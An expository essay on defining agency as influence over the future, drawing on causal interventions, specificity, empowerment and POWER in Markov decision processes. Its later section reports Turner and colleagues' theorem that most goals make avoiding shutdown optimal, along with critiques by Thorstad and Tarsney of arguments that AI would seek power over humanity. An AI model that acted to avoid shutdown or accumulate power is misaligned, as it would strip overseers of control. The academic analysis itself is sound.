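# Agency as influence over the future, and how it differs from mere activity

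## What separates a person from an air conditioner

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists use the word mostly for people, but also for animals, institutions and machines, and they disagree about what a thing must be like to have agency. One proposal identifies agency with the capacity to influence the future, so a thing is more of an agent the more later events depend on it. Nearly everything physical has some effect on later events, so the proposal needs a distinction between influence and mere activity. Activity is any change in a system or produced by it, such as motion, computation or the use of energy, regardless of what follows from that change.

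An air conditioner holds a room at 22 degrees. A robot vacuum moves around a flat, maps the rooms and cleans the floor. A person can cool a room or clean a floor, and can also found a city. All three change what happens next, and by some measures the air conditioner is the most active, since it draws several times the power of a human body. But anyone trying to predict what a district will look like in fifty years would study its people and ignore its air conditioners. The difficulty is in saying what the people have more of.

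Having a goal doesn't settle what separates a person from an air conditioner. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of which principles decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has it. The paper points out that almost anything can be described as having some goal. One can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, and a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees. A working air conditioner set to 22 degrees has a better claim to a goal than the rock does, because it responds when the room warms up. That makes it a little more like a person, but doesn't explain the difference that remains.

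The proposal concerns what a system could bring about, even if it never does. Most people never found a city, but a person can have that capacity for a lifetime without using it. An air conditioner has no way of founding anything, even if it works perfectly and has free electricity for a century.

### Eight billion parts of the world

Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, observes that certain parts of the world seem to have an unusual amount of influence over the future. On Earth, about eight billion of these parts are humans, and someone could predict much of how this region of the universe will develop by paying attention to them and little else. Flint insists that this reflects how the world happens to be arranged, not humans' interest in themselves. In his view, for better or worse, what happens to the atoms on and near the Earth now depends on what humans do.

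He compares the situation to a result in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Suppose that a function is well behaved everywhere inside a closed loop except at a few isolated points, where it shoots off to infinity. To integrate the function around the loop, one can ignore almost the whole region. It is enough to calculate one number at each bad point, the residue, then add the residues up and multiply by 2πi:

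∮ f(z) dz = 2πi · Σ Res(f, aₖ), where the aₖ are the bad points.

The whole depends on a few places, regardless of who is looking. Flint stresses that humans are not singularities of anything and that the theorem is only an illustration.

Flint's observation conflates the claim that attending to humans helps predict the future with the claim that the future depends on humans. Something can be a good predictor without having any influence. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still doesn't prevent it. The observation also holds only for some questions, since attending to humans doesn't help predict the tides or the Earth's orbit. And Flint says only that it seems true, without measurements to support it. Still, it is hard to dispute that humans will decide the fate of forests, rivers and most large animals over the next century, and a theory of agency that didn't explain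 this would miss something important.

Flint treats "agent" as one way of describing this fact, and he thinks people rely on it too heavily. His agent model divides a situation into an agent and an environment. Observations pass from the environment to the agent, actions pass back, and the boundary between the two stays fixed. For example, an engineer can sensibly treat a robot vacuum as an agent whose observations are bumps against the wall and whose actions are turns of the left and right wheels. Flint uses the vacuum to show where the model works well, and does not compare its influence with its owner's. But that comparison shows that the agent model can fit a system with very little influence, since the vacuum affects almost nothing beyond the carpet.

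### Three uses of one word

Philosophers mostly use "agency" differently, to mean the ability to act intentionally, which is roughly the ability to act for a reason. This is the standard conception, which philosophers associate above all with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. The entry *Agency* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a much broader sense, in which agency is virtually everywhere because whatever enters into causal relations acts on something.

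The standard theory adds that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire, a belief or an intention, cause it in the right way. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who intends to rid himself of another man's weight by loosening his grip on the rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental state causes the movement he had in mind, but he does not perform an action.

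By this standard a person acts and, on most views, an air conditioner does not. Dennett would ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to a thing helps predict its behavior, and machines face no special obstacle to passing that test. Most defenders of the standard theory also require real internal states that represent the world. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in the structure of their will, because they have desires about their own desires and care which ones they act on. That may well be the deepest difference between a person and an air conditioner, but it has little to do with influence over the future, such as building cities, because a hermit can examine his motives all day and change the world very little.

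AI textbooks require far less of an agent. *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli drawn from Russell and Norvig's textbook, describes an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and includes thermostats among its examples. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, with examples ranging from worms and dogs to airplanes, companies and countries. *Agents*, a section from an earlier edition of that book, also counts the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents. The book calls agents "purposive" if they prefer some states of the world to others, and groups the rest as "nature". But *Agents Situated in Environments*, another of its sections, treats purposiveness as a modelling assumption, so whether to regard a dog as purposive depends on what the model is for.

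*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether something is an agent with a profile of seven capacities: representing the environment and oneself, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding among them, planning, learning from the gap between expectation and outcome, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, only a fixed response to a stimulus. A robot vacuum has them to a small degree but still counts as an agent, since it can learn a map of the room, check for dust and turn itself on and off, whereas a speck of dust that drifts along the same path does not count. The larva of a sponge is also an agent, since it swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle.

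The profile explains much of why people can do so much more than appliances. But it covers only what is inside a system, and influence also depends on the system's surroundings. A person locked in a cell, for example, loses most of their influence while keeping all seven capacities.

One example shows that the philosopher, the textbook writer and Flint are asking different questions. A woman comes home at night and turns on the light. A burglar she didn't know was there takes fright and runs. Philosophers use this case to show that alerting the burglar was her action, even though she didn't intend it, because she turned on the light on purpose. Suppose a motion-sensitive switch had turned on the light instead. A philosopher who asks which events are someone's actions, and what the reasons for them were, will say that the woman did something and the switch did not. An engineer who wants to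 describe or build things that turn inputs into outputs can treat them alike. If the question is what later events depend on, the answer changes with how far ahead one looks. The burglar runs that night in either case, so the woman and the switch make the same difference. Over the following year, the woman can make more of a difference than the switch, because she can call the police, move house or campaign for better street lighting, while the switch can only turn on the light again.

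### Some basic concepts

Stating the proposal precisely requires a few terms. Most of the examples come from the toy "vacuum world" that Russell and colleagues use, which has a floor with two squares, each clean or dirty, and a vacuum cleaner on one of them.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the cleaner being on the left, the left square dirty and the right square clean. The cleaner can be in two positions and each square can be clean or dirty, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the situation goes through over time.

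A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does from what it has observed. The slides define it as f : P* → A, where P* is the set of all possible histories of percepts and A is the set of available actions (here, move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing). Their cleaner sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If it starts on the left with both squares dirty, it cleans the left square, moves right, cleans the right square and then moves back and forth forever. With four possible percepts (left or right, clean or dirty) and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 policies that depend only on the current percept. Only the one just described cleans both squares from every starting state.

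A *probability distribution* gives each possibility a share of the total probability, which is 1. Someone who has not seen the floor might give each of the eight states a probability of 1/8. A *bit* is one halving of the possibilities. Learning that the cleaner is on the left cuts eight equally likely states to four, which is one bit, and learning the exact state takes three bits. The cleaner's work also narrows the possibilities. If no new dirt falls, both squares are clean after three steps wherever the cleaner began, and only its position is uncertain. That leaves two possible states instead of eight, a reduction of two bits.

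An *intervention* means setting something yourself rather than watching how it varies. Switching off an air conditioner by hand on a hot afternoon makes the room hotter, which shows that the machine was cooling it. Someone who only watched air conditioners might conclude that they heat the air, because they run in hot rooms. Forcing a barometer's needle up doesn't change the weather, which shows that the needle doesn't influence it.

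*Feedback* occurs when the effects of a system's behaviour return to it as input. When the air warms above 22 degrees, the air conditioner starts and cools it, and the cooler air makes the air conditioner stop.

### The test cases

*Agency from a causal perspective* describes goal-directed agents of every size, from bacteria to humans and from football teams to governments. The first feature it lists as common to them is the freedom to choose among options. A definition of agency as influence needs to be tested on a wider range of cases, including some it should exclude. The last column of the table gives only a first impression.

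| Case | Acts for reasons? | Senses and acts? | Influence on the Earth's future, at first sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | No, on most views | Yes | Very small |
| Robot vacuum | No, on most views | Yes | Very small |
| Supernova | No | Acts without sensing | Enormous, if it is near enough |
| Bacterium or tree | No, on most views | Yes | Small singly, large in great numbers |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Large, and very unequal |
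| Government | Disputed | Yes | Large |

The vacuum learns its way around, while the air conditioner follows one fixed rule. Air conditioning changed where millions of people live, but it did so through people's choices about what to build and where to move. The unit itself only supplied cold air. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* treats the Curiosity rover on Mars the same way. The rover can carry out a few basic functions on its own, but any influence it has over the future comes through the humans who collect and distribute its data.

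A supernova, the explosion of a star, is an extreme example of activity. It releases far more energy than any human project and could end life on a nearby planet. Hardly anyone would call it an agent, except in the broad sense that includes gravity. If influence meant only the size of an effect, a supernova would have more influence than any human who ever lived.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view on which even a bacterium is a minimal agent, because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and sustains itself through its metabolism. This view excludes robot vacuums, which have no metabolism, though Chai and Railton see little reason to exclude them. Ranking by influence gives yet another ordering. A single bacterium changes almost nothing, but over hundreds of millions of years bacteria oxygenated the atmosphere, which changed the planet more than any human has.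 Trees, which turn towards the light and scatter their seeds, raise similar questions.

Any definition of agency has to fit humans, and even among humans the amount varies, from a newborn child to a head of state.

A government is a system made of people. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* calls finance, justice and government powerful because small changes to how they work could have much larger effects on the future of life. All three need humans to operate. A court with no judges, lawyers or clerks, for example, could not process a lawsuit. But the people in these systems generally do not have the power to redirect them or shut them down, and the systems' actions may not match their interests. Philosophers dispute whether a group can have beliefs and intentions of its own. A government clearly has influence whether or not it has them, but it is much less clear how much of that influence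 belongs to the government and how much to the people inside it.

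## Making a difference to what happens later

One can make "influence" precise by comparing what follows if a system does one thing with what follows if it does another. Let X stand for what the system does and Y for some later state of the world. P(Y | X = x) is the probability distribution of Y across the cases in which X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when an intervention sets X to x. The definition is then:

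X influences Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′)) for some two values x and x′.

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) explains "do" using a structural causal model, which is a list of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its causes and some random noise. To apply do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations alone. The usual causes of X then no longer affect it, but everything downstream of X still responds. The definition applies to stars as well as light switches, because nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention.

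Their example is an ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high. Warm weather raises sales by one level, and so does advertising. Warm weather also leads more people to wear shorts, but shorts have no effect on sales. Take half of all days to be warm and the shop to advertise on a quarter of days, which reproduces the figures in the paper. The chances of each level of sales are then:

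| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| do(advertise) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| do(don't advertise) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| do(many people in shorts) | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| do(few people in shorts) | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The number of people wearing shorts predicts a shop's sales better than whether the shop advertised, even though advertising influences sales and shorts don't. Knowing how many people are wearing shorts removes 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the day's sales, while knowing whether the shop advertised removes 0.41 bits. An owner who chose what to change by its predictive power would therefore hand out shorts, which wouldn't affect sales.

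A simple measure of influence is the largest gap between the probabilities that two interventions give to any outcome or group of outcomes. For advertising the gap is 1/2, because the chance of high sales goes from 0 to 1/2, and for shorts it is zero. Simoes and colleagues use a slightly different measure, called control, which is how much uncertainty about Y is left after one sets X. They note that a variable can affect an outcome without reducing the uncertainty about it. For example, a bribe that turns a 90 percent chance of acquittal into a 90 percent chance of conviction has a lot of influence on the verdict but leaves it exactly as uncertain as before.

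They also compare do(X = x) with the undisturbed system, whereas the definition above compares it with do(X = x′). The two comparisons usually agree, but they can differ for an air conditioner. Suppose that half of all days are hot and half are mild, and that the machine runs only on the hot days, so the room is always comfortable. Forcing it to run every day makes the room too cold on the mild days, and forcing it off makes the room too warm on the hot days. The room is comfortable half the time in both cases, so by the definition above, running the machine has no influence on comfort. Compared with the undisturbed system, however, both interventions have a large effect.

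The machine contributes by matching its behaviour to the weather, so fixing its behaviour removes that contribution. We can easily solve this by letting X be a policy instead of a single action. The room is comfortable every day under "run when it is hot" but only every other day under "never run", so the choice of policy does influence comfort.

### Activity without influence, and the reverse

A fan in a sealed, empty room stirs the air for as long as it runs. When it stops, the air settles within minutes, and the little heat it produced leaks out through the walls. By the next morning, almost anything one could measure has the same distribution whether or not the fan ran.

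A guard who stands still in front of a vault looks much less busy than the fan, but prevents about seven break-ins a year if thieves would break in on one night in fifty without a guard and almost never with one. An official who doesn't sign a dam permit may do even less, and a valley stays dry for a century as a result. The official's influence is the difference between the future with the signature and the future without it, so it is equally large whether or not the official signs.

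Some philosophers deny that an omission such as a missing signature can cause anything, partly because they think a cause must pass energy or momentum to its effect through a continuous process. That would tie influence back to activity. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, replies that this rule excludes too much. Blowing up a dam causes a flood, though it only removes what was holding the water back, and pulling a trigger causes a shot, though it may only release a spring. Woodward also argues that what counts as an absence often depends on what one treats as normal. Death is an absence of life, but an inquest treats it as an event and looks for its cause, while a biologist may find continued life more surprising. Comparing interventions avoids most of this dispute, since "signed" and "unsigned" are two values of one variable.

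Influence can also change while activity stays the same. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether only its developers use it or millions of people do. The computation behind any single answer can be the same in both cases.

### Supernovas, volcanoes and butterflies

So difference-making separates influence from activity. The trouble is that it doesn't keep out the supernova, and a volcano passes the test too.

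In *Some Thoughts on Agency*, Nardi says that an erupting volcano has "tremendous agentic power" but explodes without regard for where its lava flows. A plant, by contrast, has needs, and it reaches for the sun and grows flowers that attract particular bees. Nardi distinguishes need-based agency, which belongs to living things and social entities, from delegated agency, which belongs to things that carry out someone else's intentions, and conditional agency, which belongs to anything that produces unintended effects. A volcano has only conditional agency, while an air conditioner also has delegated agency. These distinctions are sensible, but they rely on needs and intentions, which a definition in terms of influence was supposed to do without.

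Butterflies raise a different problem, because something as small as a flap of the wings could have a large effect. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its state grow until the weather is completely different. One flap could therefore determine whether a hurricane hits a particular city on a particular day next September.

Suppose the chance of a hurricane there on that day is one in a thousand. In the actual atmosphere, where every molecule has a definite position, the hurricane comes if the butterfly flaps and doesn't come if it keeps still. But nobody knows exactly where the molecules are. Across all the states of the atmosphere that fit the best measurements, the hurricane comes about one time in a thousand whether or not the butterfly flaps. The flap changes the actual outcome but barely changes the distribution of outcomes that anyone could predict.

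In a causal model, the butterfly's influence over the hurricane depends on how the model treats random disturbances. If the model fixes every disturbance exactly, the flap determines whether the hurricane comes, and the butterfly has as much influence over that day as anything could have. If the disturbances vary as much as they do in a real atmosphere, the flap makes almost no difference to the hurricane's probability. The second way of measuring influence is the useful one. It still gives a large influence to greenhouse gas emissions, which change how often severe storms occur even though they don't let anyone predict a given storm a year ahead.

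One might object that this makes influence depend on ignorance, because a being that knew the position of every molecule and could do the calculation would see exactly what the butterfly had done. Woodward describes such cases without referring to what anyone knows. He calls a causal relation sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in slightly different ones.

Woodward takes an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagines writing a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The person who would otherwise have had the job goes elsewhere and displaces somebody else, and so on. These people meet different partners and have children who would never have existed without the letter. Since the children eventually die, their deaths depend on the letter. But a given child would also never have been born if one of their ancestors had spent a little less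 time in a certain bar, even if Lewis had still written the letter. Shooting someone through the heart at close range, by contrast, kills in almost any circumstances. Woodward reports that every audience laughed at the claim that Lewis's letter caused such a death.

Woodward concedes that a being with unlimited knowledge would have little use for the notion of sensitivity, but he insists that whether a relation holds under a given change in circumstances is a fact about the world. The butterfly's effect on the hurricane doesn't hold under small changes in the surrounding air, regardless of who is observing. People can still disagree about which changes are small enough to matter, so Woodward proposes stating the range of changes and judging the relation relative to it. Likewise, anyone who wants to say how much influence something has must first say which circumstances may vary.

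People's judgments about causes only partly follow the gap in probability. According to Woodward, people care mostly about whether the effect would still follow the cause in other circumstances, and much less about whether the effect would have happened anyway. He finds nothing odd in saying that a meteor strike caused him not to write a certain essay, even though small changes would have stopped him from writing it without any meteor. The gap in probability gives both considerations equal weight, so by that measure the meteor has very little influence over whether that exact essay exists, but a great deal over whether its author does. This mismatch seems acceptable, since explaining a past event is a different task from working out what the future depends on.

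Most of what depends on a person therefore doesn't count as that person's influence. Every trip to the shops changes next year's storms, just as the butterfly does. Unlike butterflies, people also have some effects, such as a dam, that would survive a great many changes in the circumstances. The effects of a nearby supernova would survive them too, so sensitivity to circumstances distinguishes people from butterflies but not from supernovae.

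### Switches and dials

Causes also differ in how finely they select their effects, which the size of an effect does not measure. A radio's on-off switch determines whether any sound comes out, but only the tuning dial determines which programme plays. Philosophers call this property causal specificity, and Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects it with what Lewis called "influence". A cause influences an effect, in this sense, if changing when and how the cause happens changes when and how the effect happens. If a girl throws a rock at a bottle slightly later, the bottle shatters slightly later, and if she throws it at another angle, the glass scatters differently.

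Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, propose measuring specificity with information theory. The idea is to ask how many bits of information about the effect one gains by learning which value an intervention gave to the cause:

specificity = H(Y) − average of H(Y | do(X = x)).

H is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits, and the first term uses the distribution of Y that results when interventions set X at random. Suppose that a switch determines whether a radio is on, and a dial determines which of sixteen stations it plays. If all positions of each control are equally likely, the switch has a specificity of 1 bit and the dial has a specificity of 4 bits, since 2⁴ = 16.

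The result depends on how likely each setting is. If the listener leaves the dial on one station 99 percent of the time and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over the others, the specificity of the dial drops to about 0.12 bits, well below that of the switch. Griffiths and colleagues accept this and argue that the specificity of a cause isn't well defined without a probability distribution over its states. This is a problem for measuring a capacity, because the radio can play sixteen stations however rarely the listener changes them. Channel capacity, the largest specificity over all such distributions, doesn't depend on how often the listener uses each setting.

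Besides fine control, "specificity" can also mean that each cause goes with one effect and each effect with one cause. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that most existing measures capture only one of these two meanings. A dial with two positions for each of eight stations offers as much choice of programme as a dial with one position for each, but only the second dial is one-to-one. Variation of information adds the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect. If all positions are equally likely, it is 1 bit for the first dial and 0 for the second. Fine control is the meaning that matters for influence over the future, because someone with two ways of getting the same result doesn't have less influence than someone with one.

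Specificity seems at first to rank humans above supernovas, as a measure of agency should. A nearby supernova is like the switch, because it either harms life on Earth or doesn't. A person with a telephone is more like the dial, because saying different things can lead to different outcomes, such as a wedding, a lawsuit or a war.

But specificity is a relation between two variables, and it can be high even if nothing chooses their values. The wind on the day of an eruption determines precisely which villages the ash will bury, but this doesn't make the wind or the volcano more like a person. Griffiths and colleagues apply their measure to coding DNA in a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA. In a cell, the DNA sequence fixes the RNA sequence letter by letter, which is about as specific as control gets. Yet nobody would try to predict the next fifty years of a district by finding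 out which of its molecules had the most specific effects.

### Agency as impact

An account in the philosophy of technology called agency as impact holds that an agent is simply whatever has an impact, regardless of its inner capacities. The account is meant to help govern machines. Many proposals for governing AI require a human "in the loop" because they assume that the human's reasoning and moral judgment will shape what the system does. But the human can also get tired, lose skills through lack of practice, and defer to the machine, and any of these may decide the outcome. A doctor who accepts every result from a diagnostic program may have all the inner capacities that philosophers require of an agent and still make no difference to the diagnosis.

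On this account, whether a thing is an agent therefore depends on what it does to its surroundings, not on what it is like inside. Suppose two doctors use the same kind of ultrasound machine. The first ignores the image and relies on her own judgment, so an intervention that added a tumour to the image would not change her diagnosis. The second relies on the image, so the same intervention would change his. The machine is an agent only in the second case, although it works identically in both.

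On this account, agency comes in degrees and is exercised through six channels: setting goals, sensing, evaluating, acting, designing and regulating. Traditionally, whoever sets the goal has the most agency, so a commander who orders a missile launch has more than the soldier who obeys. But a commander who fires at whatever a targeting program marks as hostile may have less than the program. A regulator needs to know which has more agency to decide whether to restrict the program, retrain the commander or change the rules. An advantage of this account is that the regulator doesn't need to know whether the program has beliefs, which philosophers may never agree about.

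The account restricts agency to things whose impact reaches the people who attribute agency and plays some part in what they do. Without this restriction, every rock that hits another rock would count as an agent. An asteroid that strikes a planet outside the Milky Way doesn't qualify, and neither does an alien hermit who thinks all day on a remote world. A die does qualify when someone rolls it to decide what to wear.

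This restriction excludes a supernova in a distant galaxy. But a supernova close enough to disrupt life on Earth would play a part in everyone's plans, so it would count as one of the most powerful agents in history. Two identical explosions would differ in agency only because people lived near one of them. A regulator can accept this, since nobody regulates stars. It is a much bigger problem for someone asking why the Earth's future depends on people, because the account treats the star and the people in the same way. The account also considers only actual impacts, so being able to found a city doesn't add to a person's agency if they never do it.

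The air conditioner counts as an agent too, and its degree of agency depends mostly on where it is. In a spare bedroom it affects one person's sleep. The same model in the only server room of an air traffic control centre could ground a country's flights by failing, which would give it more impact than most people have. This may be the right result for governing technology, since someone should inspect that unit first. But being in the server room gives the unit no new abilities. MacDermott and colleagues treat influence as only one of several dimensions of agency, alongside the freedom to choose among options. A thermostat can choose only how much heat to supply, and the air conditioner can only cool the room or leave it alone, while the engineer who looks after it can also move the servers.

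## How many futures a system can choose among

An engineer can do more than the air conditioner she looks after, even on a day when neither of them does anything. In a famous example from John Locke, a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and he gladly stays without ever trying the door. If the door had been unlocked, he could have left, even though he would have spent the evening the same way. A definition of agency as a capacity has to include this difference, because a system's capacity is what it could bring about, and what it does bring about is the exercise of that capacity.

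A system's capacity to choose among futures doesn't depend on how often it takes each action, just as the channel capacity of a radio dial doesn't depend on how often a listener uses each station.

### Empowerment

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed treating the world as a channel that runs from a system's actions to its own later observations. They called the capacity of this channel empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the motivation by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because they like to keep their options open. The definition is:

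empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

A is a sequence of n actions, and S is what the system's sensors read after the last of them. H is again entropy, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once one knows which actions the system took. The difference between H(S) and H(S | A) is I(A; S), the mutual information between the actions and the reading. It depends on p(a), the probability of each sequence of actions, and empowerment is its highest value over every possible p(a). The actions count as interventions, so a common cause of the actions and the reading can't inflate the result. Empowerment also depends on where the system starts.

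In a deterministic world each sequence of actions leads to exactly one reading, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) is left. H(S) is largest when all the readings the system can reach are equally likely. If it can reach N readings, empowerment is log₂ N bits.

Noise reduces empowerment. A switch that always works gives its user one bit, but one that does the opposite of what the user wants one time in ten gives only 0.53 bits. For the same reason, the butterfly has almost no empowerment over next year's hurricanes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule, which shows the difference between activity and influence. The fan in the sealed room would score zero for its influence on the next day, however much energy it used.

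The original definition assumes that the system fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, which underrates anything that works by responding. The air conditioner that faces equal numbers of hot and mild days, for example, has zero bits of empowerment over comfort if it has to decide whether to run before it knows the weather. If it can check the weather first, it can make the room comfortable every day or uncomfortable every day, which is one bit. Salge and colleagues report that Philippe Capdepuy extended empowerment to such cases with directed information:

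I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

At each step i, this counts only what the actions so far reveal about the new observation Oᵢ beyond what earlier observations already revealed.

### An air conditioner and a vacuum

Suppose an air conditioner can also heat, each step raises or lowers the room's temperature by half a degree, and nothing else affects the temperature. In 15 steps it can carry out 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different sequences of actions. But the final temperature depends only on how many steps raised it, from 0 to 15, so there are 16 possible results, or 4 bits.

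At each step, a robot vacuum on an open floor can move one tile in any of four directions or stay where it is, so over 15 steps it has 5¹⁵ possible sequences, about 30 billion. It can finish on any tile up to 15 moves away. There are 4 tiles at a distance of one move, 8 at a distance of two, and so on, which makes 1 + 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 481 tiles, counting its starting tile. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 481, or about 8.9 bits. Walls would lower this. In a ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and his co-authors used, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares), compared with 61 reachable squares on an open floor.

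These figures count only where the vacuum ends up, not which tiles it cleans. Suppose that every tile starts out dirty, that the vacuum cleans each tile it enters, and that the state also records which tiles are clean. Routes that never go west and never double back alone leave 665,857 different trails, so the vacuum has more than 19 bits. If the floor were clean to begin with, it would again have 8.9 bits.

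| What the state records after 15 steps | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner: final temperature | 16 | 4 bits |
| Air conditioner: every temperature along the way | 32,768 | 15 bits |
| Vacuum: final tile | 481 | 8.9 bits |
| Vacuum: final tile and which tiles are clean | More than 665,857 | More than 19 bits |
| Vacuum: every action it took | About 30 billion | 34.8 bits |

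The vacuum has more empowerment than the air conditioner if both machines keep the same kind of record. But an air conditioner with a logbook has more empowerment than a vacuum that tracks only its current location, even though the logbook doesn't help the air conditioner affect the room.

Klyubin and his co-authors showed how sensors affect empowerment by placing a box in the middle of an open grid. If the agent could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If it could also see the box, its empowerment was highest next to the box, because different routes to the same square could leave the box in different places and the agent could now tell these results apart. A box fixed in place lowered the empowerment of nearby squares by blocking the way, whether or not the agent could see it.

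People score very high on this measure. Someone typing a 100-character message with only 26 letters and the space can choose among 27¹⁰⁰ messages, which is a choice of about 475 bits. This supports the idea that a person has more agency than an appliance because a person has more futures to choose among, although nearly all of those messages are gibberish.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

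One could respond by asking what the options are good for. MacDermott and colleagues list two candidate measures of influence that differ on this point, channel capacity and power in Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model consisting of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power in such a model as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

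They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. V*(s) is the highest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting in state s can expect if it acts perfectly. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is then:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over many goals R.

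Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With k such states, POWER is k/(k + 1), provided the agent is patient enough that the time taken to reach a state doesn't matter. A machine that can hold a room at any of 16 temperatures therefore scores 0.94, and one that can park on any of 481 tiles scores 0.998. The second machine has more than twice the empowerment of the first, but their POWER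 is almost equal because the best of 481 random numbers is, on average, only slightly higher than the best of 16.

Turner and colleagues use POWER to prove that most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can move to any of three states and stay there, and that it is switched off in one of them. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among these states. Staying on is best in four of them, and being switched off is best in two.

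The general result compares a large room with a small one, where the large room contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the small room, with the states relabelled. For any probability distribution over goals, at least as many ways of reshuffling which state gets which reward give the large room more POWER as give the small room more. If the agent can't get into either room by another route, entering the large room is also at least as likely to be optimal under most reshufflings. Shutdown is usually a room with a single state, so most goals make it optimal to avoid being shut down. The result applies to agents that act optimally, and Turner and colleagues leave agents that learn their behaviour through training to future work.

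Some people take such theorems to support the claim that advanced AI systems would try to take power away from humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall well short of showing this. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that an agent would disempower humanity, one has to show that it cares too little about the consequences to be deterred by them, and a theorem about how many goals make power useful doesn't address this.

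Thorstad also doubts that reshuffling an agent's goals reveals much about which goals it is likely to have. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, so most reshufflings of his values would have him rob, blackmail or murder her. But his upbringing and his capacity for moral learning made such values unlikely. He expects reasonably good training to do the same for an intelligent machine. That is an empirical claim about training, which the theorem neither supports nor refutes.

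These two objections concern what an agent will do with its power, so they don't challenge POWER as a measure of capacity. Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. He imagines adding a region called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it can only move among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other region, and the theorem then implies that most goals favour going there. So either engineers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all these states as practically one outcome. If the agent would treat them as one, then we can't infer much from describing shutdown as a single state about whether agents will avoid it.

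A careful choice of goals can remove this problem from POWER. If every goal gives all the states in Dreamland the same reward, Dreamland has the POWER of a single state, however many states it contains. The problem is harder to remove from the theorem, which gives equal weight to reshufflings that assign different rewards to different numbers of sheep. And choosing the goals carefully means deciding which differences matter before calculating POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the choice of goals, and give the extreme example that if the only goal under consideration is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

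Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He agrees that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about what the agent wants. A place at medical school and a place at a music conservatory, for example, each make possible some things that the other rules out. He thinks power predicts behaviour better if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal.

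### Being influenced

Neither measure captures how much the world influences the system. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call this influence plasticity and define it as the directed information from a system's observations to its actions. A machine has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing or carries out a fixed programme regardless of what it observes.

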